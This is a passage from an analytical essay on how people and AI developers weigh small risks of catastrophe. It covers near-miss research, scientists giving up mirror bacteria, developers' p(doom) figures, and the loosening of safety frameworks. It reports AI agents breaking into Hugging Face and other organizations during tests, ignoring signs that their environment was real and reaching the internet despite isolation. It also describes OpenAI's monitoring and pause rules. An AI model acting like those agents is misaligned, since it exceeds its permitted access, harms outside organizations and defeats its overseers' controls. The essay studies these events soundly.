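Each damaged O-ring before Challenger was a near miss, an event that avoided disaster partly through luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but clearly differently after a failure. The NASA participants did so too, although NASA had lost two crews after ignoring warnings.

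In a second set of studies, participants made the risky decisions themselves. Students operated a simulated Mars rover. They received estimates of possible wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on their choices. In one study, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read an additional paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Near misses can sometimes be a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk, so Dillon and Tinsley checked whether participants were simply learning from them. They concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing the probability they would state. If a rover has a known 20% chance of breaking a wheel in each storm it drives through, it will get through three storms undamaged 51% of the time, and the risk in the fourth is still 20%. Someone may know this and still find the fourth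 storm less frightening. Similarly, Barron and Ursino found that people can overestimate a danger and still act as if it hardly mattered.

Expertise does not seem to do much to stop people from becoming less careful after a near miss. Newswise describes later research by the same group in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods or hurricanes after a near miss.

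But near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern was similar across levels of expertise.

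If a tree happens to stop a mudslide just before it reaches a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe or that only luck saved it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Evidence of some harm makes the second conclusion more likely. Dillon also describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. After Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, the apparently unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on whether people left for Hurricane Fran, so near misses may have a fairly small effect outside the laboratory.

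Organizations can influence how people see a near miss. In three other studies, MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after reading messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or the need for caution. An AI company that reports "no harm occurred" after an incident may therefore encourage more risk-taking than one that explains how close it came to causing harm.

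### Biologists who gave up on mirror life

The molecules of all known life have a fixed handedness, as a glove fits either the left or the right hand. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of these molecules. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack them either. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants worldwide.

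In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They included immunologists, ecologists and other specialists who had nothing to gain from the work. According to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), several of the others had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. One was the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working on a mirror cell and "changed track", as Common Dreams reports.

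The biologists placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead, without first agreeing on a probability of catastrophe. At Brookhaven, by contrast, physicists saw no reason to delay their experiment unless someone could show a credible danger.

The biologists also had much less to lose than an AI company. Mirror bacteria would have satisfied scientific curiosity and might have produced mirror molecules for use as drugs. These molecules can last longer in the body than ordinary ones, but chemists can already make some of them without building a living cell. In Think Global Health, two of the 38 scientists argue that research on mirror molecules should continue because the molecules can't reproduce or evolve. Biologists could therefore give up mirror bacteria and still get many of the benefits.

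The technology was also 10 to 30 years away. This made stopping easier in practice, because no company had a product to withdraw and no investors were waiting for the revenue. It has a more limited effect on the expected-value calculation, because the dangers were as distant as the benefits.

The biologists also had few competitors. Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small field had agreed not to develop mirror cells, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. A biologist who stopped therefore had little reason to fear that a rival would take over the work. Leading AI developers have large revenues, existing products and several determined rivals, so the biologists' restraint is weak evidence that AI companies would stop. It does show that experts can abandon their own goal because of the risk of a disaster that has never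 happened.

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism in July 2026, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

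It is harder to decide what to do about the research that could make mirror life possible. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that scientists had already made several of the necessary parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. Further progress could allow more people to attempt the rest. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and their methods might one day work for a mirror cell too.

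Many participants at a meeting in Paris in June 2025 thought scientists' self-restraint would not be enough. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, because excluding them could provoke a race. But scientists and governments have not yet decided which kinds of research to restrict. Researchers and drug companies would lose more from limits on useful mirror molecules than they did from giving up a mirror organism that was still far off, so such limits would be a much better test of whether people hold back when they have a lot to gain.

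### Why the cases cannot give a rate

People went ahead with the atomic bomb, the colliders and the shuttle, and have so far held back from mirror life. These four cases are too few to show how often experts accept small risks of disaster. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, three out of four would be consistent with a true rate plausibly anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The proportion also depends on what counts as a case. If each collider and each of the first 25 shuttle launches counts separately, people went ahead 28 times out of 29.

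The cases are not a random sample either, because historians and journalists write about famous projects, accidents and public controversies. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea after a week leaves little to study, and so does an engineer who accepts a small risk that never causes harm. Nobody knows how many such decisions there have been, or whether counting them would raise or lower the rate.

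The historical record also can't include a risk that ended in human extinction, so the absence of such a case doesn't show whether people were careful or merely lucky.

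## What AI developers say the risk is

Several people who build AI put the chance of catastrophe, which their industry calls p(doom), above 1 in 10. By comparison, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. With estimates this high for AI, it is hard to believe that developers go ahead because they think the danger is negligible. Either the estimates don't mean what they appear to mean, or developers have reasons to go ahead despite them.

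### Who gives which number

A p(doom) is hard to interpret without a definition of doom and a deadline, and speakers often leave out one or both. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists figures from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI; and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave the most recent figures in lectures and interviews two months later.

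| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Musk | Before September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | Up to 20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takes over | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Failures of alignment end normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | About 20% |
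| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takes over, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Nearly 50% |

Christiano's estimates are compatible because they refer to different things. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for a takeover next year. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports a 20% estimate that also covers collateral damage, which might fall short of a takeover. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives his estimate for a takeover within three years, which depends on what the companies do. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a 1-in-3 chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, though a system with this ability might never use it.

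The period an estimate covers matters as much as how it defines the risk. Hubinger's 10% over a decade comes to about 1% a year if the risk stays constant. Christiano's 10% is for a single year, and at that rate the total over a decade would be 65%. Two people who both seem to say "about 10%" can therefore differ by up to a factor of ten. News reports can also misstate the figures. Egypt Independent reported that Hubinger put the chance under 10%, when he had written that it was over 10%.

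Other leaders avoid numbers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had no p(doom) because a figure would suggest more precision than anyone has, although he did not think the risk was zero. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in an essay that disaster is plausible but not inevitable, because AI is unpredictable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S."

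Developers who find the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd have little reason to publish a p(doom), so the published figures probably make developers as a group look more worried than they are.

### What surveys add

Surveys reduce this problem because the people running them choose whom to ask. But the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

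O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. The two surveys conflict less than they seem, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

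The open question went to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, in June and July 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis, about 4% of those invited. More than three quarters worked at universities or research organizations, so the result is weak evidence of what company staff think. It also predates the AI incidents of 2026.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. The average for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. These numbers are high partly because financial damage of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic,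 as did a million deaths. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is a hundredth of the cost of a million deaths.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to what Hubinger and Christiano have in mind. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answers depended on how fast AI improves:

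| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert puts the risk at 5% by 2050, at most half of what Hubinger gives for the next ten years. Hubinger may know more, because he sees models before their release. But people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to go into alignment research. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, and some of its members might give higher figures now.

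The closest thing to a survey of AI company staff is an open letter. Egypt Independent reports that nearly 1,400 employees signed it in July 2026, urging the US government to regulate AI and slow it down. Only people who agreed with the letter signed it, so it can't show what a typical employee believes.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

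Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counts 169 million views of Coxon's post within five days, 28 times as many as for a well-known resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues agreeing with him in public. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his figure of more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

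Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman also wanted a slower pace, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Neither proposed stopping. Coxon had written that the danger might call for a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wants companies to keep training them while outside evaluators check that they spend enough time on safety.

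*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't accuse either company of faking it. In his view, researchers can see the danger and continue anyway because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

### Total risk and a company's own share

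Developers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% may go ahead because they think their own company adds little to it. A p(doom) usually covers everything that anyone might do with AI. Some developers may even think that their company lowers the total. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If this works, the company lowers the total risk on net.

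This explanation fits the calls for a coordinated slowdown well, but it is less convincing when every leading company uses it. Christiano's near-50% estimate applies if AI companies take no proactive steps, so he evidently thinks their decisions matter a great deal. As in the earlier example of five companies, each company's marginal risk can be zero even though together they create all of the danger. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon describes what may be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

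### Numbers that may never enter a decision

Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Speakers tend to give round figures, which fits this reading. A person who means "I have no idea, but it could happen" might say 10% without ever using the number for anything.

Amodei's change of mind offers some support for this. He writes that two things convinced him the industry must slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Neither is a change to his 25% estimate. If he had based his decisions on that estimate, one might have expected him to call for a slowdown in 2025.

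He answers that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so they would have had no good use for the extra time. The decision depends on how much a pause would change the risk, so even a 25% risk is a poor reason to pause if the pause would leave it at 25%.

Uncertainty isn't a good reason to ignore a p(doom) either, because the less a developer knows, the more it can gain by finding out before release. Suppose a developer thinks its next model is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. The average risk is 10%, so if a successful release gains 100 and a catastrophe loses 900, releasing the model now just breaks even. Suppose the developer can instead find out which is true by waiting a year, which would reduce the gain from 100 to 90. If the model is safe, the developer releases it and gains 90. If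 it isn't, the developer cancels it and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 45 on average, compared with zero for releasing the model now.

Interviews with scientists suggest why some people never think the risk through. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. They found an "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding and building things. One senior AI researcher wished he never had to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said people in the field know somebody will have to create laws and institutions to control AI, but think of it as "somebody else's job". Another researcher believed scientists enjoy discovery so much that they will find a reason to continue whatever the danger.

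Pay reinforces this attitude. Several interviewees pointed out that technical work pays best, so it draws the best problem-solvers away from the political problems.

The interviewees often described themselves as exceptions who cared more about policy than their colleagues did. Scientists may underestimate one another, or those who care about policy may be more likely to agree to an interview. Nathan and Hyams found some of the 15 interviewees through personal contacts and don't claim that the sample is representative. One interviewee said at the time that only a small minority of AI researchers took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously, which is clearly no longer true of Anthropic's senior staff. But someone can take a danger seriously in conversation and still leave it to a colleague at work, much as Barron and Ursino's students overestimated the chance of a loss and gambled anyway.

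### Accepting a large risk for larger benefits

Some developers may think the gamble is worth it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. According to the blog post *On AI Doom*, he calls himself an optimist because he puts the chance of a very bad outcome at only 25%.

By the break-even formula, a 25% risk is acceptable only if the catastrophe is at most three times as bad as success is good. At 10% the limit is nine times, and at 50% the catastrophe can be no worse than success is good. People who count future generations could hardly think the catastrophe falls within these limits, unless they thought AI would also protect those generations from other dangers. Bostrom's calculations about longer lives show that it might for those who count only people alive today.

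O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In their own survey, 87% of respondents thought the benefits at least balance the risks.

The large benefits explain why somebody would want to build AI, but competition better explains the hurry. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that AI would prevent every death in the world, roughly 60 million a year, and that a two-year delay would lower the chance of extinction from 25% to 15%. The delay would lead to 120 million deaths but save 800 million lives on average. A developer who wanted these benefits for humanity would wait, unless a rival was going to use the two years to build the same thing less carefully.

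The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks neither is the real motive. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the only dangerous AI agents are those that work for days without supervision and with hacking tools, and that the companies could abandon them with almost no loss of revenue. He guesses that the companies keep developing them out of a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. The claim about revenue seems doubtful, since the companies increasingly sell agents that work alone for long periods. But such a belief could make a developer accept a risk that no ordinary profit would justify.

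### Warnings and reassurance as marketing

These explanations assume that the speakers mean what they say. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them over smaller rivals. Hubinger's post came about ten weeks before Anthropic's record stock market listing, and the warnings evidently didn't deter investors. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) concedes that AI companies are flawed messengers for such reasons, but thinks that people should take the warnings seriously. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

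The charge fits Coxon poorly. He quit two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so a higher valuation there no longer benefited him. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too. Skeptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which shows that he planned the publicity but doesn't explain why current Anthropic employees agreed with him.

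Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is also hard to explain as advertising. It gave the company's opponents material to use against it when Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. The day before the listing, critics published a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, and more than 1,000 people have signed it, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

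Reassurance can also be marketing, because a company that seems safe finds it easier to attract customers and avoid regulation. NASA similarly needed Congress to believe in the shuttle. Anthropic's official response to the resignation was that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". If executives sound calmer in the press than in private, as Coxon claims, their published figures may be too low.

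A statement is better evidence of what someone believes when it goes against their interests. Coxon's warning and Hubinger's admission are fairly credible by this standard, but a company's praise for its own safeguards is not. Amodei's 25% estimate is harder to judge because it could help or hurt Anthropic. None of this shows whether the sincere speakers are right. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security experts argue that the incidents so far call for tighter oversight, not panic.

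### The same belief, opposite choices

Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and agreed in public about the danger, yet Coxon left the industry and Hubinger stayed. Christiano gives higher estimates of the risk than Hubinger and has just joined OpenAI's board. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Wilkins asks why anyone with such beliefs would keep working there.

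Christiano may hope to lower the risk from inside. He argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A p(doom) doesn't help in judging whether a board member can bring about such a pause.

Someone who states a 10% chance of catastrophe has probably thought about it and considers it possible. The figure doesn't show what they hope to gain, whose losses they count, or how much they think their own decisions affect the outcome. Predicting their choice would also require, at least, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if their company held back. A developer who thinks that stopping would lower the chance from 40% to 39% would expect to save 80 million lives on average by stopping. So would a developer who thinks it would lower the chance from 1% to zero, even though the first developer's p(doom) is 40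 times as high.

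## What AI developers have done about the risk

Coxon and Hubinger show that a stated probability is weak evidence of what a person will do. Giving up something valuable is stronger evidence. A developer that delays a profitable model must expect some benefit, but that benefit could be a smaller chance of catastrophe, less legal trouble, a better reputation or an advantage over rivals. A developer's conduct is good evidence of concern about catastrophe only if the other motives would not have led to the same decision.

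### Thresholds without a probability

The leading developers have published safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities that serve as risk thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model acquires one. Anthropic has four thresholds: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones, being in a position to sabotage important work unnoticed, and automating AI research. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "critical capability levels".

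None of the three companies' frameworks sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause one, and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One executive might think a 1 in 100 chance meets such a standard, while another might insist on 1 in a million.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies do use numerical benchmarks for risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction, if spread over ten years, is about 100 times the reactor benchmark, even though damage to a reactor's core might not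 kill anyone.

AI developers have a good reason for not giving a number for the probability of catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can even list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. Aviation engineers, by contrast, know most of the ways an aircraft can fail and can measure how often its parts break. OpenAI doubts that developers can soon make safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, because models change in complex ways at each new level of ability.

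Carpenter and colleagues also warn against relying on past experience, because a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Other industries estimate losses from events that have never happened. A US government program asks insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over the middle of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, in which one group writes detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The results would be rough, but developers could compare them with a limit.

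Legal and public relations departments may prefer not to have a written limit on acceptable risk. If a company wrote that it accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, critics would keep quoting the sentence and lawyers would cite it in court. The lack of a written limit is therefore only weak evidence that executives have never thought of one.

### How the rules have changed

Developers rewrite their frameworks often, and the changes go in both directions:

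| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests for dangerous abilities every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Two risk levels instead of four, and persuasion no longer tracked | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers employees with sophisticated skills who try to steal a model | Looser |
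| February 2026 | Anthropic | No more promise to keep risks acceptable whatever rivals do, but regular public risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for its most capable models | Stricter |

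Developers gave sensible explanations for some of the looser rules. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that the delay improved them. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because OpenAI's first framework had defined the Critical level for persuasion as the ability to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

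The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its policy. Since 2023, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this had not yet happened.

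The change looks worse because Anthropic dropped its promise at about the time the promise was starting to matter. Two weeks earlier, the company had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. However, reaching the threshold would mainly have required a written case on the risks of misalignment, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway.

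Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he helped develop responsible scaling policies in 2023 partly to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that can't train its next model until the safeguards are ready has a strong reason to finish them. This works only if people believe the company would stop. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay recalls Anthropic employees explicitly telling them to hold the company to the policy as a firm commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change to version 3 broke promises people had relied on in important decisions.

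*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, is less critical. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one rival lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too,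 but its executives at the time would decide.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which allows the company to change its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). If several developers have such a clause, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their rules. The race models predict the same result when the most reckless developer sets the level of safety.

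Competition is the simplest explanation for these exceptions, and both companies more or less say so. A developer that cared only about catastrophe might write the same exception if it believed falling behind would leave the technology to somebody worse. Readers can't tell from the rules which motive a developer has, because the rules require the most restraint when developers have the least to lose from it.

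When a developer's strictest rules apply also depends on how it defines its thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires either models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration, which it defines as double the earlier rate of progress. If a year used to bring a ninefold improvement, doubling the rate means bringing two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI progress must actually speed up. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI keeps it at ninefold, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is likely to continue, whereas it wants to detect AI improving itself faster and faster. This is a fair reason, but under this definition AI could be doing a large share of the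 research before the strictest rules apply.

The law explains some of what developers have done. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act to define which models it covers. Rules that a company is legally required to write are weak evidence of its priorities. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal obligations, so changes to that policy are better evidence.

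### Anthropic's claim that the risk is low

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as of July 15. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, lists the three dangers the report covers: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the first risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, had also called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible".

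The step is hard to interpret without numbers. It could be a change from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 0.1% to 1%. The more severe rating was at least against the company's commercial interests, since it came three months before the company's stock market listing. But lawyers may have welcomed it, because investors can sue a company that has hidden a risk from them.

In the report, Anthropic also admitted to embarrassing mistakes. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one case, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. A company that cared only about its image would have left these out. They also show that careful people at a company with unusually strict procedures still make basic mistakes.

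METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But METR reached this view mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training them to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

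Models' abilities are growing quickly, so it matters why the risk was rated low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough to cause one, misaligned enough to try, and able to defeat the safeguards. If the probabilities of these are 1%, 20% and 50%, they multiply to a total risk of 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. To keep it at 0.1%, Anthropic would have to make the combined chance of misalignment and failed safeguards 50 times smaller.

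A developer that correctly reports a low risk today because its models have limited capabilities, rather than because its safeguards are good, therefore has to reassess the risk with every new model. At some point it will have to stop or find a better argument. Nothing in METR's review suggests that Anthropic has found one yet.

Outside reviews seem to influence what Anthropic publishes. After an earlier review of the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. But changing a report is much easier than changing a training schedule.

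### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents, and that month it judged the models' behavior misaligned. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

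ABC7 mentions the objection that the companies had disabled some of the models' guardrails for testing. This makes the incidents weaker evidence about how released models behave. But it is less reassuring about the companies, because they removed the guardrails believing that the test environments were secure.

OpenAI responded by delaying some of its own work. On August 18, 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. It had also stopped many other research tasks until it could move them to more secure systems.

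Over time, the new monitoring will reduce the amount of work OpenAI can do by more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, so a team with a fixed amount of computing power can do only about 83% as much of this work as before (100 / 120). When the system detects something worrying, it should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they have to pause the run, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay.

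OpenAI also announced stronger isolation of its research systems from the internet. About a month later, on September 20, an agent in training reached the internet anyway. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Ord and colleagues had warned about this kind of flaw in safety arguments.

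OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on October 1, after 11 days. But Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause only on September 25, so the wider pause lasted about six days. Together, the August and September pauses lasted less than three weeks.

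OpenAI now trains models without a connection to the live internet and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### Warnings or proof that safeguards work

OpenAI mostly treated its incidents as warnings, although people often take a near miss as evidence that they are safe. It named the assumption that had failed and said it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* presented the incidents as a reason for stricter standards across the industry. The company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the rewrite to the break-in and to signs that Astra was reaching a critical level of hacking ability.

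Anthropic at first came closer to treating its safeguards as proven. In August, after its own models had broken into other organizations, it argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its September assessment was much more critical of the models, and Amodei called for a slower pace that month. A company can evidently hold both views within a few weeks, perhaps because different people write its public statements and technical reports.

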